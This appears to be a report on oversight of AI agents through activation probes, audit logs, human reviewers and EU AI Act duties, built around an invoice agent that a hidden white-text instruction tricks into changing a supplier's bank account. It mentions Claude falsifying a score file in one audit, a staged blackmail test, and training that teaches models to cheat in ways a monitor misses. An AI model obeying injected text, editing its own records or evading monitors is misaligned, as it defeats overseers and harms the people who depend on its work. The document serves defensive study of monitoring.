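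The last row assumes that a fifth of the false alarms and eight of the nine real ones concern actions the company can't undo. More than a quarter of the clerk's cases would then be real, up from one in twelve. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. However, 81 alarms would go only into the log, including one real one. Someone should check a sample of those, and the company should treat a change to a supplier's phone number as irreversible, because it can make a later theft possible.

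Sending a human reviewer fewer cases may make the system safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitor that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred, and argues that the second can lead to worse outcomes because the reviewer's attention runs out. This result comes from modelling, with no human reviewers involved.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Figures from a real company are even less encouraging than the example. In October 2026, the data company Snowflake described a review of 610 internal agent sessions that its detector had flagged. Reviewers confirmed 21 as dangerous activity, classed 2 as candidates, and needed more context for 26. The other 561 were authorised engineering and security work.

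Of the flags, 92% were false alarms, and between 3% and 8% were real, depending on how the 28 open cases turn out. At six minutes each, the 610 reviews would take 61 hours, or nearly three hours per confirmed case. Snowflake doesn't present these figures as the detector's accuracy in live use. They also don't measure how many dangerous sessions the detector missed, because reviewers saw only sessions it had flagged.

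The detector monitors transcripts rather than activations, and mainly looks for people using agents for cyberattacks. Most of its false alarms came from legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake found that neither the agent's technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing who had requested the work and whether they were authorized to.

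Activations probably wouldn't have solved this problem. An engineer testing the company's defences and an intruder may give the agent the same commands, and the engineer's permission may exist only in another system. If the model doesn't read that permission, its activations can't contain it. A company would do better to attach the missing facts to the alarm. For the invoice, these would include the purchase order and how long the supplier has used its current account.

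### How often people catch the problem

Approval fatigue sets in when people have clicked "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure by itself is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

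According to the blog Hyrax, people in a test by Anthropic blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The share that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the comparison while arguing for automatic review as the default, so independent confirmation would be useful.

Some people avoid approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review was a factor in 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make clear what a command would do.

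Even if a system flags every action that exceeds the user's request, the person may still approve some of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Another group saw only the ten actions that a language model had escalated, which included all seven, and blocked 53.9% of the seven.

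Some of those approvals may have reflected what people wanted, since most participants were happy for the assistant to phone the airport about a flight. But 43% of the group with the language-model filter also let the assistant read private messages. A third group, which wrote rules in advance, did even worse. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the bad actions they were asked about.

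Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the visible tests didn't catch. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This is a reason not to judge reviewers by the number of alarms they clear.

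An obvious failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved six people, so the real drop may be smaller.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 303 people working with agents that an attacker had compromised. People noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time when they saw only a notice at the start, and 25% of the time when an alert interrupted their work. The alert helped most when the problem was easy to check. It raised detection from about 10% to 50% in a web-search task, but only from 9% to 15% in an email task. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so its comparisons need caution. It also found that some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more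 after seeing alerts, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected.

Automation bias means relying too heavily on an automated system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, distinguishes following bad advice from missing problems that the system didn't flag. The clerk could refuse an honest supplier because of a false alarm, or skip the phone call because there was no alarm. Skipping the call is likely to cost more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, as phoning a supplier does.

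A trained clerk may do better than these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in another four. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

### What to put on the clerk's screen

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the information on the reviewer's screen matters. In one scenario, an agent may send an outside auditor only summary totals from a set of invoices. A hidden instruction gets the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

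Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Each person used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original rule and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
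| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their result in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. If a clerk did as well as the volunteers with the last screen, the company would stop about seven of its nine detected unsafe tasks a day and wrongly refuse about 14 safe ones. With the shortest description, it would stop about four and wrongly refuse about eight. A real clerk would see far fewer unsafe requests than the volunteers did, so these estimates may overstate how well the clerk would do.

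For the invoice, the screen should show the old and new account numbers, the rule about accounts on file, and where the new number came from, which was an email. It should also show the text the agent was reading just before the signal. That text is white on white, so a clerk who opened the original email would see nothing wrong. The screen has to display it in black, exactly as the model received it, and label it as text from outside the company. The agent's summary is a poor substitute because it may repeat the attacker's story.

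The clerk may mistake a probe score of 0.91 for a 91% chance of fraud, so the monitor's track record on similar actions would be more informative: "Of the last 60 alarms about bank details, 5 were real." But this could also encourage the clerk to approve the next flagged action without checking it, so the €48,000 at stake should appear next to the track record.

It is harder to know what to do with a J-lens word such as "manipulation". None of these experiments showed people a probe score or a word from a model's activations. The word could help the clerk see what kind of problem to look for, but it could also prejudice the clerk against an agent that has done nothing wrong, as "leverage" might have in the staged blackmail test.

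The nearest evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who tested a screen with green ticks next to the requirements the agent had assessed as met, including some that were not. Accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%, but participants' average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The study had only 12 participants, so this is weak evidence, but a one-word verdict could plausibly have the same effect.

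Showing the word last is a sensible precaution. The screen could first highlight the white line with a neutral message, such as "The monitor reacted to this text, which may be an instruction to the agent." The clerk would record a provisional decision and then see the word. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that people rely less on a machine's advice if they decide before seeing it. The company could also plant some test cases and show the word in half of them to find out whether it improves the clerk's decisions.

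### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit. Paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these rules probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, which the article specifically mentions. Few people in *Are You Sure?* noticed an attack after seeing a single written warning, so such a warning is unlikely to achieve much.

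Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. Neither article requires a company to read activations or have a person approve every action, and neither limits the number of alarms per reviewer. But a company would struggle to argue that its oversight was effective if its only reviewer had time for just 80 of the day's 109 alarms.

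These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

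## What should the audit log record?

If the clerk approves the invoice agent's change of bank details without phoning the supplier, the €48,000 could go to an attacker. An investigator appointed afterwards couldn't tell from the email and the tool calls whether the agent recognised the trick or was deceived by the white text. A stored internal signal could help with that question but probably couldn't settle it. The signal would be much better evidence of what warning the company had and what people did about it.

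### What a stored score can establish

If the log contains a score of 0.91 from an exposure probe, taken just after the agent read the email, the investigator can be sure only that this probe calculated 0.91 from this model's activations at that moment. If the probe has been accurate on similar emails, the score is also good evidence that the model registered the white text as an instruction. It is weak evidence that the model recognised a trick, because exposure probes can also respond to instructions that the model doesn't treat as attacks.

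A high probe score may be only weak evidence that the agent recognised a trick. In an invented example, the probe scores above 0.9 in 80% of similar test attacks where the agent's written reasoning calls the instruction a trick, and in 60% of those where it accepts the instruction as genuine. An investigator who initially thought the agent was equally likely to have recognised the trick or been fooled would, after seeing a score above 0.9, put the chance that it had recognised the trick at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. Real figures would also depend on sorting the cases by the agent's written reasoning, which may leave out what the agent recognised.

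A low score would also be ambiguous, because the agent might have been deceived or the probe might have missed the attack. J-lens words such as "injection" and "fake" would be more direct evidence that the agent recognized the attack, but Anthropic hasn't published how often they appear when an agent hasn't recognized one.

The audit log doesn't show an investigator the model's hidden intent. Gao concludes that even a probe that beats a text monitor doesn't reveal such intent, because the model calculates its activations from its input.

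The investigator can learn more by running the same version of the model on the same email several times, then on a copy without the white text, and then on some genuine letters about changed bank details. If the genuine letters also score about 0.9, the original score means very little. If they score about 0.2, the model was responding to something that ordinary supplier letters lack. The reruns would also show how often the agent obeys the white text. But they are possible only if the log contains enough detail to recreate the original conditions.

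### A record of the account change

The table sets out one record for the invoice agent. It is a sketch, and all the entries are made up.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task, agent and requester | Task 48213, invoice agent, started by the accounts mailbox | Collect every record from the same task |
| Tool call and its fingerprint | Change the account number of supplier 771 | Match the score to the exact call that ran |
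| Model version | The exact build, including any quantization | Rerun the same model |
| Probe version and target | Exposure probe 3.2, "the latest tool result contains an injected instruction" | Look up the probe's training data and error rates |
| Layer and position | Layer 40, last token before the agent began to write | Take the same reading again |
| Score | 0.91 | Compare it with scores from genuine emails |
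| Threshold, comparison rule and alarm unit | Alarm if above 0.80, counted per task | Check whether the alarm was correct under the rule |
| Times | Reading at 10:02:14, call finished at 10:03:03, gateway's decision at 10:03:04 | Establish whether the warning came early enough to stop the call |
| Policy version and decision | Rules of 1 March; hold for a person | Check whether the gateway followed the company's policy |
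| Reviewer and response | Clerk 7, approved after 16 seconds, no phone call | See who decided, and on what evidence |
| Outcome | Supplier reported the missing payment 34 days later; fraud confirmed | Count this alarm as a true one |

With these entries, the investigator can repeat the gateway's decision exactly. The score of 0.91 was above the 0.80 threshold, and the policy in force required a hold. To recompute the score, the investigator also needs the text, the model and the probe. The agent's behaviour is the hardest to reproduce, because an agent that reasons before acting may do something different on the next run. Similarly, other researchers can use Gao's published files to recompute the results from saved scores, but not to regenerate the activations or the agents' actions.

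The log should record the comparison rule, including whether a score equal to the threshold raises an alarm. In Gao's earlier files it did, but the final analysis counted only scores above the threshold. Gao had to check whether this correction changed any decisions, and it didn't, because no test score equalled a threshold. A company that rounds its scores to two decimal places would have many ties, so the same correction could change its decisions.

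Most facts an investigator needs about a probe are the same for every reading, so they belong in a separate register of monitors. Gao recommends that such registers tie each score to the eight contract fields and reject scores with problems such as a mismatched alarm unit. Each log record then needs only the probe's version number, because the register holds the rest, including which genuine invoices were used to set the threshold.

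The gateway should record when each score arrived as well as the provider's timestamp. A score stamped 10:02:14 is no use as a warning if it reaches the company at noon. It should also record any missing score and why it is missing.

The agent must not be able to edit the log, or it could falsify its own record, as Claude did with the score file in the Opus 4.6 audit. A common protection is to include in each record a fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing or removing a record creates a detectable mismatch. This only works if someone keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint where the agent can't reach it.

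The audit log should record what people did as well as what the AI agent did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, similarly says that an organisational chart doesn't prove human oversight, and that the evidence is a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened.

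In the invoice case, the entry for the clerk's review may be the most informative in the record. The monitor gave a warning and the gateway held the call, but the clerk approved it after 16 seconds. The record should also include what the clerk's screen showed, because a clerk who saw only "Update supplier record?" indicates a different problem from one who saw the white text and approved the change anyway.

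### Activations, scores or alarms

A company could store the agent's raw activations, so that an investigator could try analysis methods invented after they were recorded. However, activations take up a lot of storage space.

Assume a large model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer for each token, stored at two bytes per number. One token then takes:

8,192 × 80 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

That is about 1.3 megabytes per token. The activations for a task with 20,000 tokens, each counted once, take up about 26 gigabytes. The table gives totals for a company that handles 10,000 tasks a day and keeps everything for six months (183 days). It assumes ten tool calls per task, four bytes for each score, one kilobyte for each record and 109 alarms a day.

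| What the company keeps | Size per task | Six months | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer, every token | 26 GB | 48,000 TB | Nothing about the activations |
| One layer, every token | 328 MB | 600 TB | Readings from other layers |
| One layer, once per tool call | 164 KB | 300 GB | Which words in the email set off the probe |
| One score per token | 80 KB | 146 GB | The chance to apply a new probe or the J-lens |
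| One record per tool call | 10 KB | 18 GB | Both of the last two |
| Alarms only | 1 KB per alarm | 0.02 GB | Everything about attacks that raised no alarm |

Recording activations from every layer is impractical, but recording a single layer is more manageable. In Gao's tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, one layer's activations took up roughly 4 to 43 megabytes, depending on the length of the text.

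A log of only the alarms takes little storage, but it omits the cases most likely to need investigating. An alarm gives the company a chance to stop an attack, so a large share of the thefts that succeed will be ones the monitor missed, and the log would contain nothing about them. The company also couldn't calculate its false-alarm rate, because it wouldn't know how many safe tasks the monitor had checked. If the log included the monitor's score for every tool call, the company could see, for example, that a missed attack had scored 0.78 against a threshold of 0.80, and work out how many more alarms a threshold of 0.75 would have caused.

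The company can get most of the benefits of raw activations without storing them by keeping the complete text and rerunning it through the same version of the model, as Yeats and colleagues did. At about four bytes a token, the text of a task takes 80 kilobytes, about 330,000 times less than the full activations.

This works only while somebody still has that version of the model. A company using a closed model depends on the provider for this, and providers retire old versions. The text also has to contain everything the model received, including any hidden instructions from the provider. Even then, rounding can differ slightly between machines, which matters for a score very close to the threshold.

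A reasonable compromise is to keep the text and one record per tool call for every task, and to keep one layer of activations only for tasks that raised an alarm. At 109 alarms a day, each on a different task, those activations would take up 6.5 terabytes over six months. The company should also keep one layer for a random sample of other tasks, so that it has some activations to study when it learns of an attack the monitor missed.

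### What OpenTelemetry standardises

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software companies common names for monitoring data, so that one company's tools can read another's records. It has been extending these conventions to generative AI. According to Wang (2026), on the blog of the AI-infrastructure company TrueFoundry, the generative AI conventions cover model operations, token usage, agent steps, message content, evaluation results, and calls made through MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they were still marked as in development and had no official release.

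A company can already use parts of OpenTelemetry's conventions for its audit log. The *Gen AI* page defines fields for an agent's name, identifier and description. The basic unit of a trace is a span, which records one operation and its duration. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a call to a model that produces a response or requests a tool call.

Wang's list has no category specifically for activations or scores derived from them. The evaluation result is probably the closest fit, since a probe score is also a number attached to a piece of the agent's work. Companies can add their own fields for the layer, threshold and probe version, but other vendors' software won't be able to interpret them until the names are standard. The span for a model call also describes the call from the client's side, whereas a probe runs on the model server, so the provider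 would have to send the score to the deployer before the deployer could record it.

A more immediate problem is that OpenTelemetry's add-on for OpenAI's software records the text of prompts and answers only if the company switches this on, according to the database company Greptime (2026). That default protects privacy and saves space. But if a company had left it unchanged, the record would show an investigator that the agent called the model at 10:02, without including the white text.

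### Articles 12, 19 and 26

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which probably don't include the invoice agent. Its logging rules are still a useful guide to what a regulator expects from a log, and they would apply to a similar agent that ranked job applicants.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reflects this year's amendments, these logs must help identify situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. The article prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database the system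 searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires providers to keep system-generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page describes a matching duty for deployers. Both duties cover only logs the company controls, and other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can change the period.

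The condition about control matters for internal signals because the deployer has no log to keep if a probe score never leaves the provider's server. Once the provider sends the score and the gateway stores it, the deployer's copy is under the deployer's control. It is less certain whether that copy counts as a log "automatically generated by" the high-risk system. A probe built into the model server looks like part of the system, but a company could argue that a monitor from another vendor is a separate product.

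*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed both the oversight rules and these articles to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

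None of the three articles mentions activations or requires a company to compute an internal signal, but they may still apply to a signal that already exists. If a provider's probe raises an alarm because an agent seems to be following an attacker's instruction, that alarm looks very much like an event "relevant for" identifying a risk. Leaving it out of the log would be hard to defend, though no court or regulator has yet applied the article to such an alarm.

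A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives this reading some support, though it isn't binding and predates the amendments. Its list of common log contents includes the model's version and settings, its inputs and outputs, any additional information the system generates, and any alerts. A probe score could fall under additional information, and an alarm is an alert. The guide also recommends that companies start from the risks and decide, for each measure they take against a risk, whether they will later need evidence that it worked. A company that relies on a probe to catch injected instructions would need a record of the probe's readings.

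### The standard for AI system logging

The Act doesn't specify a log format, but standards bodies are developing an international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. It describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. *StandICT.eu's Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft, the last stage before publication. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, already lists the international version as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and the European version as a final draft. In January 2026, iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page gave 14 June 2027 as the planned European publication date, less than six months before the first logging duties apply.

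The standard's published scope covers events in AI systems generally, without singling out internal signals. AESIA's guide also refers to a separate European draft, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A company building a log now can make its fields easier to convert later by keeping them separate and clearly defined.

### Personal data in stored activations

The invoice email contains a person's name and perhaps a sole trader's account number. A company that deletes the email but keeps the activations may still have this information. First-layer activations encode little besides which token is at each position, so anyone with the model could match them to its vocabulary and recover much of the text. Middle-layer activations are harder to read, but researchers have trained probes to detect personal information in them and have trained other models to describe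 them in sentences.

Someone with access to stored activations might be able to turn them back into the original text, such as a customer's letter. This is an inference from how models work, not the result of a measured attack on a company's archive, but it is a strong enough reason to protect the activations as carefully as the text and to delete both at the same time.

Scores can be personal data as well. If the log links a high fraud score to a named sole trader, the company has recorded a possibly false suspicion about that person. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can generally ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them and ask it to correct errors. The log also records how fast each clerk works and how often they are wrong. For high-risk systems at work, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires employers to inform the affected workers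 and their representatives before use. Replacing each clerk's name with a code such as "Clerk 7", and storing the name elsewhere, reduces the privacy risk but doesn't make the record anonymous.

The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog, describes the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems as a legal baseline for retention schedules, but that minimum doesn't entitle a company to keep everything for longer. It doesn't apply to the invoice agent, so the company needs its own reason for each retention period, such as how long a supplier usually takes to report a missing payment.

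The company could, for example, delete the text and activations after six months and keep the scores, decisions and outcomes, without names, for two years. After the first deletion, it could still measure its false-alarm rate but could no longer recompute old scores. It would also need a way to suspend deletion for a case under investigation. Under the amended Act, the European Commission's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to retain any data it considers necessary for checking compliance.

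Gao recommends strict access control and minimal retention for monitoring logs. This is particularly important when agents handle passwords, because a thief who gets into an archive of full transcripts could find all of them there.

### A warning on file

The record in the table would be awkward for the company in court. It shows that a warning came 50 seconds before the gateway held the call and that an employee approved the change without checking it. The supplier's lawyer would argue that the company knew about the danger and did nothing.

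The text of Article 26 supports this argument for high-risk systems. If deployers "have reason to consider" that using a system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Nobody knows yet whether a score of 0.91 is such a reason, because the duty doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A single alarm is a weak reason if only one in twelve alarms is real. Several confirmed attacks through the same mailbox would be a much stronger reason, and the log would show when the company learned of them.

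A lawsuit over the invoice agent would more likely be an ordinary negligence claim, in which a court typically asks whether the company acted reasonably given what it knew or should have known. An alarm in the log is evidence of what the company knew. This argument is plausible but untested for signals from a model's activations, and the answer may vary by country.

In most cases, it would be a mistake for a company to leave the signals unrecorded because that seems safer. A court can ask what the company should have known as well as what it knew, and the first question may be just as hard to answer for a company that chose not to receive the warnings. The company would also lose evidence in its favour. If the clerk had phoned the number on file and an accomplice inside the supplier had confirmed the new account, the log would prove that the company had taken the alarm seriously. Deleting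 records after a dispute has begun would look far worse than any score in them.

A complete log also guards against hindsight bias. After a theft, people tend to focus on the one alarm that preceded it. Over six months, the company in the example would have had about 20,000 alarms, of which about 1,650, or about 8%, were real. Without the other records, a judge could easily read a score of 0.91 as a 91% chance of fraud.

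The log creates a serious problem for a company that collects alarms it has no time to answer. With only one clerk, the company in the example would record 29 unanswered alarms every day. The company should decide in advance which alarms need a person and which only go into the log, and record its reasons with the policy version. A rule that lets small payments go ahead after an alarm will be easier to defend than a queue that nobody had time to finish.

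## Who can read the signals, and does relying on them make them less reliable?

For most agents, only the provider can read the activations, so the company with money at stake has to trust the provider's report of any internal signal. Using a signal to train the model can make the signal less reliable, because training may change the signal without changing the behaviour. Using it to hold payments doesn't have this effect, because the model stays the same.

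### Who runs the invoice agent's model

The company could use a closed model through the provider's interface, pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

| Arrangement | Who can read the activations | How the company can check a reported score | Who can repair the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model behind an interface | The provider | Only by sending in test emails and counting the alarms | The provider |
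| Open-weight model on a host's machines | The host, and the company if the host allows it | By rerunning the text on another copy of the model with the same probe | The host or the probe's supplier |
| Open-weight model on the company's machines | The company | By recomputing it | The company |

Goodfire's monitors on Baseten belong in the middle row. Anyone checking a score there needs the probe's weights as well as the model's, and a vendor may want to keep the probe secret. A company that runs everything itself has the most control, but it has to build and maintain the monitor and can't use the leading closed models.

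In all three arrangements, the unpaid supplier will complain to the company. *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring* says that businesses in general remain responsible for the financial, regulatory and reputational damage their agents cause. Whether the company can recover any of the €48,000 from a provider or host depends mostly on the contract.

It may also be hard to tell who made the mistake. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report by the US standards agency NIST, which found that providers, deployers and application developers each know things the others don't, and that this can obscure who is accountable. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes the same problem for a bank that uses agents to sign up clients. Even if the bank is willing to pay for complete logs, several companies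 hold the data and don't share it.

### Mitiga's request to the providers

On 13 July 2026, a week after Anthropic published its J-space research, Mitiga asked Anthropic and every other leading developer to give business customers internal readings from the agents they use. Providers could send raw J-lens lists, signals derived from them or finished alerts, as long as security companies could build on the format.

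Mitiga compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began renting out computers through EC2 in 2006 but didn't release CloudTrail, the log that let customers investigate activity in their accounts, until November 2013. For about seven years, companies ran important systems on infrastructure they couldn't properly audit. AWS added GuardDuty, a threat detector that draws on those logs, in 2017. Mitiga expects AI to follow the same order, with logs first and controls afterwards.

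The comparison with CloudTrail works well for the balance of power, since customers again depend on what the provider decides to show them, but less well for the content of the records. A CloudTrail entry records a definite event, such as an account deleting a file, whereas "manipulation" in a J-lens readout is an estimate with no published error rate. Mitiga accepts that there would be false positives but replies that security teams have built useful programs on far noisier signals. It also thinks turning the J-lens into a product is closer to a business decision than a scientific problem. That seems nearly right for a probe that detects injected text, but building an alarm for planned fraud is still a scientific problem.

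Mitiga sells threat detection based on logs and says it intends to be ready on the first day a feed opens. It would gain from a feed even if the readings added little to the transcript, though this doesn't make the request unreasonable.

In one use from the proposal, a company could examine an agent's readings in a test environment before giving it any real passwords, so it wouldn't need a live feed. This would suit signals about the model rather than a single action, like those in Anthropic's deliberately corrupted models.

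### Trade secrets, cost and attackers

Mitiga gives the same answer to all three objections it anticipates, although some are stronger than others. It says that each deserves engineering work and that none is worse than leaving agents unobserved.

Cost is a weak objection to probes and a moderate one to the J-lens. Assume a model with 70 billion parameters, 8,192 activations per layer and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Producing one token takes roughly 70 billion multiplications, and a linear probe on one layer adds 8,192. A J-lens reading of one layer adds far more:

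8,192² + (8,192 × 128,000) ≈ 1.1 billion

Reading one layer adds about 1.6% to the work of producing a token, so reading twenty layers at every token would add about 32%. By comparison, Anthropic's real-time text classifiers can add about 20% to the cost of running a model, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. Reading the twenty layers only once per tool call would add almost no work.

The strength of the trade-secret objection depends on what the provider shares. Raw activations for millions of prompts would give a competitor much richer material for imitating the model than its text alone. J-lens lists contain less information, and a single score reveals very little. The lists might still expose a provider's hidden instructions. In the Claude Opus 4.6 audit, for instance, researchers traced the word "hiding" to the model's instructions about tool calls.

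An attacker who got access to a feed could also use it to learn which attacks the monitor misses, so a company would have to restrict the feed to its security staff.

### Activations, word lists, scores or verdicts

| What the provider shares | What the company could do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Apply any probe, including its own | Very large files that may contain personal data and reveal the most about the model |
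| J-lens word lists | Notice problems that nobody trained a probe to find | No known error rate, and words that are easy to misread |
| A probe score for each tool call | Choose a different threshold for each kind of action | Means little without the probe's error rates |
| A verdict of "alarm" or "no alarm" | Act at once | The provider chooses one threshold for every customer |

For the invoice agent, the score is the most useful of these. The company wants to hold a change to a supplier's phone number on weaker evidence than it would need to hold a €200 payment, and it can't do that if the provider returns only a verdict. The company can also use scores from its own genuine invoices to set its thresholds.

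If an agent's log includes word lists, a customer who found "murder" in one would probably complain, even though Claude produced that word while behaving well in the blackmail test. Enough complaints would give the provider a reason to make the readings look nicer. Filtering words out of the feed would mislead customers, and training the model until the words stopped appearing could be worse.

### What Anthropic's inference hooks send

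Anthropic lets some customers check an agent's work before the agent continues, but the check uses text rather than internal signals. Anthropic announced the feature on 5 August in *Inference hooks* (2026) for Claude Enterprise, the version of Claude for large organisations. A hook is a point where Anthropic's software pauses and requests a verdict from the customer's own security server.

Anthropic contacts the server at two such points. Before Claude starts generating, Anthropic sends the conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls. If the customer has switched on a setting called "Validate tool calls", Anthropic also sends the calls Claude has just written, before any of them runs. This second check is newer. When the security vendor Cisco described its own server for the feature, the hook covered only prompts.

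The server never receives activations or scores derived from them. According to Anthropic's technical guide, *Develop an Inference hooks integration*, it also doesn't receive Claude's hidden reasoning, the system prompt, tool definitions or raw file contents. Each message has a field for extra information, which Anthropic currently leaves empty. That field could hold a probe score, but Anthropic hasn't announced plans to include one.

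In the invoice attack, the text of the email would reach the server as a tool result. Extracted text includes white lettering, so the server could read the planted instruction. If the instruction were part of a scanned image, the server would not receive it, because Anthropic doesn't send images. When Claude then asked to change the account number, the server could compare the new number with the one on file.

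The server can only return "allow" or "deny", and its answer applies to every tool call in the response, so it can't approve a lookup and refuse a change in the same response. The time limit is five seconds by default, and the customer can raise it to at most ten, which is too short for a clerk to phone a supplier. The server would therefore have to either deny the change and name accounts payable as the contact, or allow it and rely on the company's own gateway to hold it.

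The handling of failures is also fairly blunt. Anthropic's current overview page, *Inference hooks*, describes a single organisation-wide setting that either blocks requests or lets them through unchecked when the server doesn't answer. After repeated failures, Anthropic stops contacting the server and applies that setting to every request. It waits ten minutes before testing whether the server has recovered. In the meantime, it logs no individual hook decisions, only a single entry marking the start of the gap.

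The hooks also cover only Anthropic's own products for Enterprise customers, such as Claude Code and Cowork. They don't cover agents that companies build on Anthropic's programming interface, and they aren't available through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. An invoice agent that the company had built itself would probably have no hook.

Where the hooks do apply, the company could use them to create a substitute for one internal signal. Its security server could run a small open-weight model on the text Anthropic sends and probe that model for injected instructions, as Dong and colleagues did with other agents' transcripts. The company would need hardware fast enough to finish within the time limit, and the probe would indicate only whether the agent had been exposed to injected instructions, not whether it had committed to following them.

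### Has any provider opened a feed?

Mitiga's *J-Space, Ten Weeks On* reported in September that there was still no feed, and no provider of a closed model appears to have announced one since.

Providers have instead extended their own monitoring. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all customer use of the model with tools, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says takes significant compute. The overview doesn't describe a feed of alarms to those customers. Inside OpenAI, activation probes are the first filter, and NDTV Profit reports that the company also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes them for further review. This is a sensible way to estimate what the probes miss, but only OpenAI sees the estimate.

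### Why training can change the signal and not the behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes whatever a model did to earn its reward more likely. If the model earns rewards by cheating, the obvious response is to subtract points whenever a monitor detects cheating:

reward = task score − penalty × monitor's score

The model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating in a way the monitor doesn't detect, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

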